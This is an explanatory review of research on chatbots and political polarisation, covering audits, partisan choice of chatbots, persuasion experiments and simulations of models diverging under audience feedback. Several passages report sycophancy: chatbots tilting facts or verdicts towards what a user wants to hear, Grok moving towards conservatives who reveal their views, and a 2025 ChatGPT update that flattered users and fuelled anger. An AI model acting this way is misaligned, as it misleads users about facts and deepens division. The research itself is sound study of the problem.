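None of these three audits followed real people using consumer apps. Törnberg and Schimmel used questionnaires, Hagar wrote the memories himself, and Timoneda reached the commercial models through their APIs and ran the others on his own equipment. The audits are good evidence that current systems can answer people differently along political lines, but weaker evidence of how often consumer apps do so.

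The number of voters who consult chatbots about elections is still modest. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information. Of those, 76% wanted candidates' positions, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes what may be a more typical request for help. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. He told it that he usually voted Republican, except when the candidate belonged to Trump's movement, and that he held left-wing views on immigration.

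Voters with different priorities should get different comparisons of candidates from the same facts, so not every difference between users is a sign of trouble. Differences are worrying when the system changes the facts or sources to suit the user, or adjusts its own verdict to match theirs. In a long conversation, these can be hard to tell apart from helpful tailoring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a concern that chatbots present candidates' views from the voter's own perspective. A better audit would have users with different politics give the system identical criteria, and check whether it described the candidates in the same way.

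Systems also differ in accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, rated 89% of GPT-5.5's answers about voting as accurate, specific and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. The gap does not obviously favour any party, but if one party's supporters preferred the less accurate system, they would be more likely to miss a voting deadline.

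Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how AI answers about elections vary from user to user. They have said it is too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Race, religion, sex and age

The three audits varied users' political views, party or trust in the media, but not their race, religion, sex or age, so they cannot show whether a Muslim and a Christian, or a woman and a man, get different answers to the same question.

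In an experiment on Japanese elections, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented voter profiles that varied in gender, region, type of area and policy views, and collected 36,300 party recommendations. Changing the voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the demographic details moved them by only 0.5 to 7 points. All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though other parties held identical positions on the issues in question. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information available about the parties.

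Small demographic effects are reassuring here, since a woman and a man with the same policy views should usually get the same advice about parties. But larger differences are still possible in advice about health, careers or family life, where stereotypes can have more influence. Hagar cites other research in which users' stated identities changed models' recommendations.

Audits on those subjects would be harder to interpret than political ones. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old who ask how to start running should get different answers, and an audit that counted every difference as bias would penalise a system for sensible advice. But if both ask whether immigration raises crime, their ages are no good reason to answer them differently.

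## Do people choose like-minded AI, and does it divide them?

Two AI systems with opposite politics can divide people only if people with different politics choose different systems, and the answers then change what they believe or how they feel about the other side. Several studies of Americans support the first condition. Support for the second is much weaker, and some evidence suggests that chatbots pull people towards the middle.

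### Who chooses which system

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues tested the first step in *Political Identity Drives Choice of Large Language Models* (2026), a working paper whose main results Törnberg and colleagues report. They asked 1,884 Americans to judge answers from four AI systems and later to pick a system for a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' real names and others saw neutral labels.

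Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the paid one. In a two-way choice, a 19.9-point gap would mean about 60% of each party picked the system it favored and 40% picked the other. Politics clearly influenced the choice, but many people still picked the system favored by the other party.

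The gap grew in the paid task, even though money gave people a reason to set politics aside and look for the best system. Perhaps a system that shares someone's politics also seems more accurate to them. But the paid task came second, so experience with the systems could explain some of the increase.

Participants also returned to a system they had preferred earlier 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The published estimates imply rates of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with real names, so brand names increased repeat choice but don't explain most of it. Törnberg and colleagues caution that people also return to a system because they think it is good, not only out of habit.

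Similar sorting occurs outside experiments. On X, users can reply to a post and ask a chatbot whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests sent in English to Grok and to the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both chatbots were available on X, so the difference did not arise from Democrats and Republicans using different social networks. But some people may have chosen based on their opinion of Grok's owner, Elon Musk.

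Grok's reputation may well have mattered more to Republicans than its answers. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked Americans to judge the political slant of models released by late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing of all, according to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, yet Republicans were turning to Grok for fact-checks in those same months. Grok's answers may since have come to match its reputation. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that, on average, liberals approved of the default answers of every model except Grok more than conservatives did.

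Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of sorting. Someone can sincerely want an unbiased assistant and still pick the one that shares her politics, because its answers seem unbiased to her.

People divide more sharply along political lines when choosing an AI whose politics are obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 293 Americans chose between two fact-checking chatbots after being told which kinds of news outlets each would consult. The examples included *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one, and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning chatbot. Most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one, though more than a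 third chose the left-leaning chatbot. Participants had no neutral option, so the experiment cannot show how many would have preferred one.

### A precedent in social media

Social media users can sort themselves sharply by politics once they have other platforms to move to. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the American elections of 2020 and 2024. On Twitter, which was renamed X between the two elections, the share of links to left and centre-left outlets fell from 64% to 44%. By 2024, Bluesky, a newer rival, had a strongly left-leaning user base.

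Bluesky's users in 2024 also resembled Twitter's users in 2020 in the outlets they engaged with most. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern, Bluesky scored 0.61 for similarity to Twitter in 2020, while Twitter in 2024 scored 0.48. When Di Martino and colleagues combined the 2024 users of both platforms, their mix of political leanings looked much like Twitter's in 2020. They describe this comparison as qualitative, but it suggests that people who had once shared a platform had split between two.

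Users whom the researchers could follow across both elections kept roughly the same average leaning, so the platforms changed mainly because different people used them. Sorting on this scale can therefore separate people without making them more extreme.

AI systems may not divide their users as thoroughly as social networks do. People join a social network to reach other people, so when some leave, their friends have a reason to follow. A chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends all use a different one, and people can easily use two. But Twitter's history suggests that a widely shared system can lose much of one political group within four years.

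### What slanted chatbots do to people's views

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to versions of GPT-3.5. The researchers instructed each version to favour liberal views, conservative views or neither, without telling the participants. Participants completed two tasks in random order. In one, they discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

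The chatbots moved people even when they came from the other side. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the budget:

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Not all of these changes differed significantly from those the neutral chatbot produced, but the overall pattern was clear. If everyone used the other side's chatbot, the two parties would move closer together.

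The worry is that people will choose their own side's chatbot instead. In the budget task, like-minded chatbots also pushed people further towards their own party's priorities. They had less effect in the discussions of obscure topics. For example, the conservative chatbot did not make Republicans significantly more favourable to conservative proposals than the neutral one did. Fisher and colleagues think those Republicans already agreed so strongly that their support could not rise much.

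Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not, though people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Both results are only correlations. The model is also long out of date, and its instructions made it far more partisan than an ordinary chatbot.

He and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.1, and studied beliefs about facts. They set up a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, limited each one's web search to outlets on its own side, and told it to reflect that side's outlook. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and to cite professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines, checked four with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second, 293 people checked all eight with the chatbot they had chosen.

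| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots assigned | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Trust was rated from 1 to 5, so these changes are substantial. Corrections worked for both liberals and conservatives, and it usually made little difference whether the chatbot shared the person's politics. The exception was in the first experiment, where true headlines that favoured the other side gained less trust from people who saw the chatbot as politically distant than from people who saw it as fairly moderate. False headlines showed no such pattern. The second experiment could hardly test for it, because most people had picked a chatbot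 close to their own views.

The second experiment also had a less reassuring result. Conservatives and liberals began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, but after a chatbot correctly confirmed the headlines, conservatives trusted them slightly less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest that some conservatives distrust the fact-checking sites that both chatbots cited. Choice may not have caused this gap, because people were not randomly assigned to choose their own chatbot.

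Wrong verdicts also persuaded people. People trusted true headlines about two points less, on a five-point scale, after a wrong verdict than after a correct one. The chatbots probably made more mistakes on harder headlines, so the verdict may not explain all of this difference. He and colleagues built both chatbots to check facts carefully, and each was right about most headlines. The right-leaning one was somewhat less accurate, correctly identifying 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. People who choose chatbots by their politics may therefore get different facts as well as a different slant.

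Real chatbots disagree more. Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same post on X, the two agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called a claim true while the other called it false. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since even human fact-checkers agreed on only 64% of a sample of 100 posts. But if Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity and both believe the answers they get, the two groups will form opposite beliefs about a claim whenever the chatbots directly contradict each other.

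### An adviser that wants to please

The chatbots in those experiments had fixed politics. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse a different problem, raised by systems that adapt to their users. In the model, an AI adviser has more information than the user about a question of fact. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

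An example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the true effect of a tariff on jobs is +2, on a scale from −10 (very harmful) to +10 (very helpful), so an honest adviser would tell every user +2. This adviser's answer is instead 60% truth and 40% what the user would like to hear. A supporter of the tariff would like to hear +10 and gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. An opponent would like to hear −10 and gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8.

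If both users mistake the adviser's agreement for information, they now disagree by 8 points about a fact, even though they asked the same adviser the same question. Egorov and Sonin conclude that an adviser of this kind can polarise people who underestimate how much it tailors its answers to please them, and make them more radical.

A more sophisticated supporter could recover the true figure by subtracting the 4 points of flattery from 5.2 and scaling up what remains. In practice she would still learn less than from an honest answer, because real answers come in words and are imprecise, and scaling up the answer also scales up the imprecision. When the truth changes by one point, the adviser's answer changes by only 0.6 of a point. If the wording might be off by a point in either direction, she could work out the truth to within 1 point from an honest answer, but only to within about 1.7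 points from a tilted one.

Egorov and Sonin also find that more sophisticated users can make the adviser's advice worse. A plausible explanation is that when users discount flattery, the adviser has to flatter them more to please them. Users who know more about the subject, however, get more informative and less slanted answers.

The model also differs from the usual picture of an echo chamber, because political distortion does the least harm when people already believe what they would like to believe and the most when their wishes and beliefs conflict. For example, a pleasing adviser can offer much more comfort to a supporter of the tariff who suspects that it is destroying jobs than to someone with no doubts. If this is right, such advice would do the most damage to people who are having second thoughts, including some who might otherwise have moved towards the other side.

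Whether this happens depends on how much real systems adjust their answers to please users, which varies between systems. Timoneda found that Grok leans towards conservatives who reveal their views, so a conservative who picks it because it seems to share her politics may then get even more agreement. Egorov and Sonin suggest testing systems by separately varying what users want and what they already believe. An audit that only introduces the user as a Republican changes both at once, so it cannot show which one the system is responding to.

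### Evidence that chatbots moderate

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, according to the news site Hvylya. He had the most widely used chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. He gave half of these users no political background and based the others on the beliefs of real Americans. Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All of them moved hardliners away from the extremes, even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics.

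Burn-Murdoch suggests that AI could moderate political views, rather than polarise them as social media does, because AI companies compete to offer accuracy while social networks reward sensational posts. But chatbots can moderate hardliners and still divide people who used to agree. Suppose that political views run from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, and that GPT draws its users a quarter of the way towards −2 while Grok draws its users a quarter of the way towards +2. A GPT user at −8 moves to −6.5 and a Grok user at +8 moves to +6.5, so they end up 13 points apart instead of 16. A GPT user and a Grok user who both started at 0 end up one point apart.

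Because the users were simulated, the analysis shows which way chatbots push people's views but not how much those views change. It is also in some tension with evidence from Timoneda's audit that some chatbots move towards their users' views. A chatbot could do both, for example by agreeing with a hardliner's general position while softening its most extreme claims, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

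In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They estimated each comment's politics by counting words and phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress tend to use.

After the release, liberal-leaning commenters posted more liberal comments, and conservative-leaning commenters posted more conservative ones. The average shift would have moved a typical commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But the comments also became more civil, with toxicity falling enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile.

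Wang and colleagues trace the ideological shift to comments that appeared to have been written with AI, which tended to adopt the stance of the post they answered. This reinforced people's views when they replied to their own side and moderated disagreement when they replied to the other side, but the reinforcement was stronger. The shift was largest among people who rarely posted, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI help. Civility improved more widely, even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, perhaps because polite replies encourage politeness.

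The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. They ran several tests to rule out other explanations, such as the 2022 midterm elections. Their measure of politics may also have counted some changes in vocabulary as polarisation, because ChatGPT may simply use more of the phrases that politicians use.

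The improvement in civility needs similar caution, because affective polarisation is about how people feel. Someone who despises the other party can ask ChatGPT for a polite reply to one of its supporters. The forum may be a better place to argue, but the comments alone cannot show that its users dislike each other less.

### When one side distrusts a shared model

Giving everyone the same model would stop people from sorting themselves between systems, but some may trust it less than others. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased against their party. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each participant had a short conversation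 with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful.

Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that developers had trained ChatGPT on data skewed towards the other party's sources. A stronger version also suggested that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had ties to that party, and showed him with one of its politicians. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans with Nancy Pelosi.

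Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The stronger warning also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People given that warning wrote more and argued back more, and afterwards they trusted AI less and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again.

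The effect was similar in both parties, so it does not depend on Republicans being especially suspicious of AI. But politicians and the media may warn one party more often than the other. If only one party had heard the stronger warning, two groups that started with the same mistaken belief would have ended about a third of a point apart after talking to the same chatbot. This is a drawback of a shared model, though ChatGPT still persuaded people who had read the warning, and it is unclear from a single conversation how long the distrust lasted.

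A chatbot's politics mattered more here than in the fact-checking experiments, perhaps because DiGiuseppe and Robison told people explicitly that ChatGPT was biased against their party. He and colleagues named only some of the outlets each chatbot would use, and both chatbots supported their verdicts with links. An accusation of bias may reduce trust more than the bias itself does, in which case politicians could make people trust even a well-balanced system less.

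Knowing which AI wrote a fact-check can be enough to make people distrust it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when told that the fact-checks came from Grok, but not when told that they came from Perplexity, even though the people who asked Perplexity for fact-checks on X were mostly Democrats. An AI used mainly by one party can apparently still be credible to the other.

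Distrust of AI also has to be compared with distrust of the alternatives. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could be more effective than traditional methods at discouraging Republicans from sharing false claims by other Republicans. People who think journalists are against them may see AI as more neutral.

Distrust has not yet produced the split Rozado fears between people who accept AI's authority and people who reject it, at least not in how often they use AI. *The Politics of AI* found that in early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently, a gap that was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. These figures don't measure trust, though, because people can use AI to write emails without trusting what it tells them about immigration.

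Offering people several models with different politics might reduce distrust. Hall told Stanford GSB that people might feel less coerced if no single company seemed to dictate values to everyone. He also asked whether using an AI that only tells people what they already believe would be good for them. Existing experiments cannot show whether distrust of a shared model divides people more than separate models do, which a developer would need to know to choose between the two.

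### The missing long-term study

The experiments on slanted chatbots and on bias warnings measured people's views minutes after a conversation. The Reddit study covered a longer period, but its data could not show who used AI. A better study would follow several thousand people for at least six months, including an election campaign, and question them again some months later.

Researchers would first ask participants which of several assistants they wanted, then randomly decide what each person got. Some would get their choice, some an assistant with the opposite slant, some a shared assistant that both parties had rated as fair, and some no assistant. All the assistants should run on the same model, so that they differ in politics but not in quality. Researchers should ask for preferences first because people who want a like-minded assistant may already be more partisan than those who don't.

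If like-minded AI divides people, the gap between the parties should grow more among those who got their choice than among those who got the shared assistant. If distrust of a shared system is the greater danger, the reverse should happen. Researchers would need to measure factual beliefs, policy positions and feelings towards the other party separately, since Wang and colleagues found that disagreement and hostility can move in opposite directions. They would also need a large sample, because most people probably discuss politics with a chatbot only occasionally and any effect may be small.

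Such a study would be difficult to run. Some participants would stop using an assistant they disliked, so researchers would have to keep them in the analysis and compare people by the assistant they were offered. Secretly giving people a slanted assistant during an election would be hard to justify, but telling them about the slant could weaken its influence, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings did. The best compromise may be to describe each assistant's politics openly, as a company selling it probably would. Researchers would then have to repeat the study outside the United States, and with religious and other groups that do not correspond to two parties.

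## How feedback from separate audiences can drive models apart

In the experiments on like-minded chatbots, each system's politics stayed the same. But commercial systems change with every update, and some developers train their updates partly on users' reactions. If Republicans and Democrats use different systems, each system may learn mostly from one party's reactions and become more like its existing users.

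Törnberg and colleagues call this process the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It requires three conditions. First, people's politics must influence which system they choose. Second, feedback from each audience must have a lasting effect on the system, including on how it answers questions that users didn't rate. Third, these changes must affect which system people choose next. For example, a system that has moved right attracts more conservatives, whose feedback moves it further right.

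The first condition has some support from the experiment in which Republicans were more likely to pick Grok and Democrats more likely to pick Claude. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second by training models, and explored the third only in a simulation. Models could drift apart without the third, because people who choose by brand or habit still give different feedback. But the gap would stop growing once each model had adapted to its audience.

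### Two copies of one model, two audiences

Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B). One copy learned from the feedback of an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from an audience with those proportions reversed. Both copies were trained on the same questions and candidate answers, so only the audience differed.

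The researchers simulated the audiences. They took the 500 training questions on which the two parties were most divided, all from a collection of Pew opinion polls, and had the model write eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users then judged the answers. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer with the most support among real Democrats and rejected the one with the least, and simulated Republicans did the same using the opinions of real Republicans. The researchers trained an adapter on these judgments by direct preference optimisation.

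Both copies then answered 160 other questions that also divided the parties. The researchers repeated the whole process five times for each model.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that leaned more Democratic on average. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs of one model would be 1 in 32. This consistency is better evidence of the audience's effect than the percentages in the table, because training is partly random and two copies with identical audiences might also disagree. The researchers did not train such a pair for comparison.

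The copies were also closer politically than the table suggests. The researchers scored each answer by its margin, the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did. An answer that 50% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose has a margin of 20 percentage points. The two copies' average margins, inferred from other figures in the paper, differed by only about 2 to 5 points. Many of the differences between their answers must therefore have had little to do with party, or have cancelled out.

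Gentler training had much less effect. With one pass through the data instead of two and a third of the learning rate, the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. But disagreement grew with repeated feedback. In a still smaller Qwen model, it rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50, although the questions and the audience's views stayed the same. The researchers ran each of these settings only once.

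### From one topic to another

A spiral would be more limited if feedback affected only the topics that users rated, so that rating an answer about taxes didn't change answers about immigration. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues removed one broad topic at a time from training and tested the copies on that topic alone. The topics were foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economic policy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration.

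Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions on average, or 33.7% when the researchers worded the prompt differently. They also kept at least about two-thirds of their political difference. The larger models were less consistent. Mistral's copies showed stable political differences mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of the differences between GPT-OSS's copies varied with the topic and the prompt. Some of these tests were very small. The foreign-policy test had only eight questions, so one changed answer moves its result by 12.5 percentage points.

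*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that preference tuning aligns a model only shallowly and leaves its partisan structure intact, which may explain the transfer. A model that has learned from ordinary writing which views on taxes and immigration go together might shift on both after feedback about one. Nobody has shown that this happened in Qwen, and the uneven results for Mistral and GPT-OSS suggest that such links vary between models.

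### How a small difference could grow

To study what happens when people keep choosing models and the models keep learning from them, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Every user and model has a position on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Users cluster around −0.4 and +0.4, and the models start close to 0. In each round, every user picks a model, and each model then learns from the users who picked it.

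The appeal of a model to a user is

U = −α|x − z| + ρ

where x is the user's position and z is the model's. The parameter α is the user's sensitivity to political fit, and ρ is a bonus for the model that the user chose last time, which is zero in the main simulations. The probability that the user picks a model is e^U for that model divided by the sum of e^U for all the models.

After the users have chosen, each model moves:

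new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from the model's own users, which reflects their positions. The feedback rate η sets how far the model moves towards those positions, and λ sets how strongly it returns to neutral.

A case with two models shows how these equations interact. Suppose users sit at −0.4 and +0.4, and each model draws 90% of its audience from one side. The right-hand model's average user is then at f = 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model stops moving when η(f − z) equals λz, which gives z = ηf/(η + λ). With a feedback rate of η = 0.05 and a pull of λ = 0.01, it settles at 0.05 × 0.32/0.06, or about 0.27. The left-hand model settles at about −0.27.

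A user at 0.4 is now 0.13 from the nearer model and 0.67 from the other. With a sensitivity of 4, the difference in appeal is about 2.13, so she picks the nearer model 1/(1 + e^(−2.13)) of the time, or 89%. That is almost the 90% split that the case began with, so the division roughly sustains itself. A stronger pull changes the outcome:

| Pull to neutral | Model positions | Chance of picking the nearer model | New audience averages |
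|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.27 | 89% | ±0.32 |
| 0.05 | ±0.16 | 78% | ±0.23 |

In the second row, the new audiences are more mixed than the ones that produced the models' positions, so the models move closer together. This mixes the audiences further, and the split fades. These figures come from applying the equations by hand to a simplified case and do not appear in the paper.

In the same simplified case, a tiny difference between the models grows only if users are sensitive enough. With a feedback rate of 0.05, the sensitivity α must be above 3 when the pull is 0.01 and above 5 when the pull is 0.05. Even with no pull, α must be above 2.5, because otherwise each model's audience is more moderate than the model and draws it back towards the middle.

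Real users' sensitivity is uncertain because the human experiment did not measure how far apart people thought the two systems were. The 19.9-point gap between the parties' choices implies a sensitivity of about 4 if people saw the systems as 0.1 apart on the line, but only about 2 if they saw them as 0.2 apart. Under the same two assumptions, the smaller gap in the experiment's first task implies a sensitivity of about 2 or 1. The results are therefore compatible with either a spiral or no spiral. Törnberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a much wider set of simulations, although their main simulations used a sensitivity of 4, near the top of the range.

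Growth can also be slow. With a sensitivity of 4 and the weaker pull, two models at ±0.05 would divide users about 60 to 40, similar to the split in the paid task of the human experiment. Under the equations, the models would take about 100 rounds to reach ±0.20. A round does not correspond to a month or a product release, so this figure cannot be converted to calendar time. The third condition makes a large difference, because if people kept choosing 60 to 40 whatever the models did, the models would stop at about ±0.07.

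In the full simulation, the models' final positions had a correlation of 0.97 with their starting positions. A model that happened to start slightly to the left usually ended up further left, though no developer intended it. Habit strengthened the effect. Shuffling the feedback between models while leaving people's choices alone removed most of the divergence. This suggests that sorting drives models apart in the simulation mainly when each model learns from its own audience.

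### Specialisation can serve users well

Models that diverge may also suit their users better. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study groups of people who move towards whichever service makes the fewest errors for them, while each service trains on whoever uses it. They prove that each group ends up with a single service in any outcome that recovers from small disturbances.

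Dean and colleagues see this as largely good. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest total error is stable, and more services lead to better predictions. They suggest that if one language model is better at creative work and another at homework questions, people will use each model for the task it does better.

This supports the argument for group targets, since a single model for everybody must compromise. But the calculation measures only how well a model serves each user by that user's own standard. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each want to hear that their side is right about whether crime is rising. Two models, one for each user, could satisfy both perfectly while contradicting each other about a fact. Specialisation is much easier to defend when users differ in their tasks or tastes than when they disagree about evidence.

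Brand loyalty can also make specialisation worse for users. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a person who follows a fixed preference for one service with probability τ, and otherwise picks the service that performs best for them. When τ is at least one half, a service can end up serving its loyal users perfectly and everyone else extremely badly, even though a single model could have served them all well. Other people stay away because the service performs badly for them, so it gets no data from them and never learns to serve them better.

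Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialisation trap. They prove that it can occur by constructing a market in which it does, but this doesn't show that it is common. A chatbot with mostly conservative users might similarly become poor at understanding liberals' questions, which would give liberals a reason to avoid it even if they didn't mind its opinions.

The proposed remedy is for a service to query its rivals' models and train partly on their answers, which contain information about people it does not serve. In tests with data on films, census records and product reviews, this improved services that had been stuck with poor accuracy. It works when, for example, the rival is a known market leader or most rivals perform well for the whole population. Those conditions are hard to apply to politics, because questions of value have no correct answer to copy, and a company that trained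 on a single rival's answers would also pick up its political slant.

### One model that tells each side something different

A developer could keep supporters of both parties by adapting one model's answers to each user. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues gave the models each user's party. Mistral, whose separately trained copies had diverged least, adapted its answers most clearly. Qwen, whose copies had diverged most, barely adapted.

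This suggests that personalisation might lead one model to answer each group differently, instead of separate models growing apart. If a model already gives Republicans and Democrats the answers each group prefers, neither has much reason to leave, and feedback is less likely to push the whole model in one direction. But the pattern comes from two small models with one training run each, and the third model tested, GPT-OSS, responded inconsistently to party labels.

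Much larger systems can adapt without this special training. When Törnberg and Schimmel identified the asker as a conservative Republican, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers more than the other four models they tested.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how user feedback can encourage this kind of agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

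OpenAI did not report the update's effect on politics, and it suspects that several changes contributed. But the episode shows that feedback pooled from a politically mixed audience may stop a model from taking one party's side while still rewarding it for agreeing with each user. A developer that pools feedback also has to check that the model gives the same facts to users with different politics.

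The two kinds of separation can also combine. This may happen with conservatives who choose Grok, which Timoneda found moves towards their views. Separation inside one model is easier to correct in one respect, because the developer can pose as two different users, ask the model the same question and compare the answers without data from its rivals.

### Pooling feedback and limiting drift

Törnberg and colleagues tested pooling on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They began with two copies that learned from separate 90/10 audiences, then replaced a growing share of each copy's feedback with feedback drawn from the whole population.

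| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Replacing a quarter of the feedback removed a third of the disagreement. Full pooling also reduced the difference between the copies' average political margins from 5.7 percentage points to 0.9. The last row roughly shows how much disagreement arises by chance, because both copies learned from the same population. The gently trained copies of the larger models disagreed about as much, so chance may explain much of their disagreement too.

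The 75% row may be the best guide to the effect of present-day sorting. If the whole population is evenly split, mixing one part of a 90/10 audience with three parts of that population gives a 60/40 audience, about as lopsided as the choices people made in the paid task. For this small model, the row suggests disagreement on perhaps 10% of divisive questions instead of 32%. The estimate is rough because the researchers ran each level of pooling only once.

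A company with several versions of a model can easily train them all on the same feedback, but pooling feedback across companies is much harder. Even if Grok learned from all of its users, it would still be learning from an audience that leaned Republican.

A company could instead give more weight to feedback from the side that uses its product less. With a 60/40 audience, each minority user would count 1.5 times as much as each majority user. With a 90/10 audience, each would count nine times as much, so a tenth of the users would have half the influence. People who choose the other party's favourite chatbot may also be unrepresentative of their own party. And the company would have to ask about or infer its users' politics, and many people would reasonably object to that.

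Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could coordinate without exchanging raw user data by using shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards, independent audits and feedback systems run in the public interest. They doubt that companies would keep this up voluntarily, because companies want to protect their data, distinguish their products and please their existing users. Someone would also have to define the shared target.

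Limiting how far each update can move a model, which researchers call regularisation, requires less coordination. A company can do it alone, without knowing anyone's politics, by penalising drift from the original model more heavily during training. In the simulation, the pull λ plays this role, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 damped the divergence.

Regularisation has two drawbacks. First, it also slows what a model learns from users about non-political matters, such as whether its explanations are clear. Second, the starting point may not be neutral. The simulation places it at 0, midway between the two groups, but most real systems lean left on policy questions. Strong regularisation would preserve that lean, and conservatives could fairly say that the company was ignoring their feedback.

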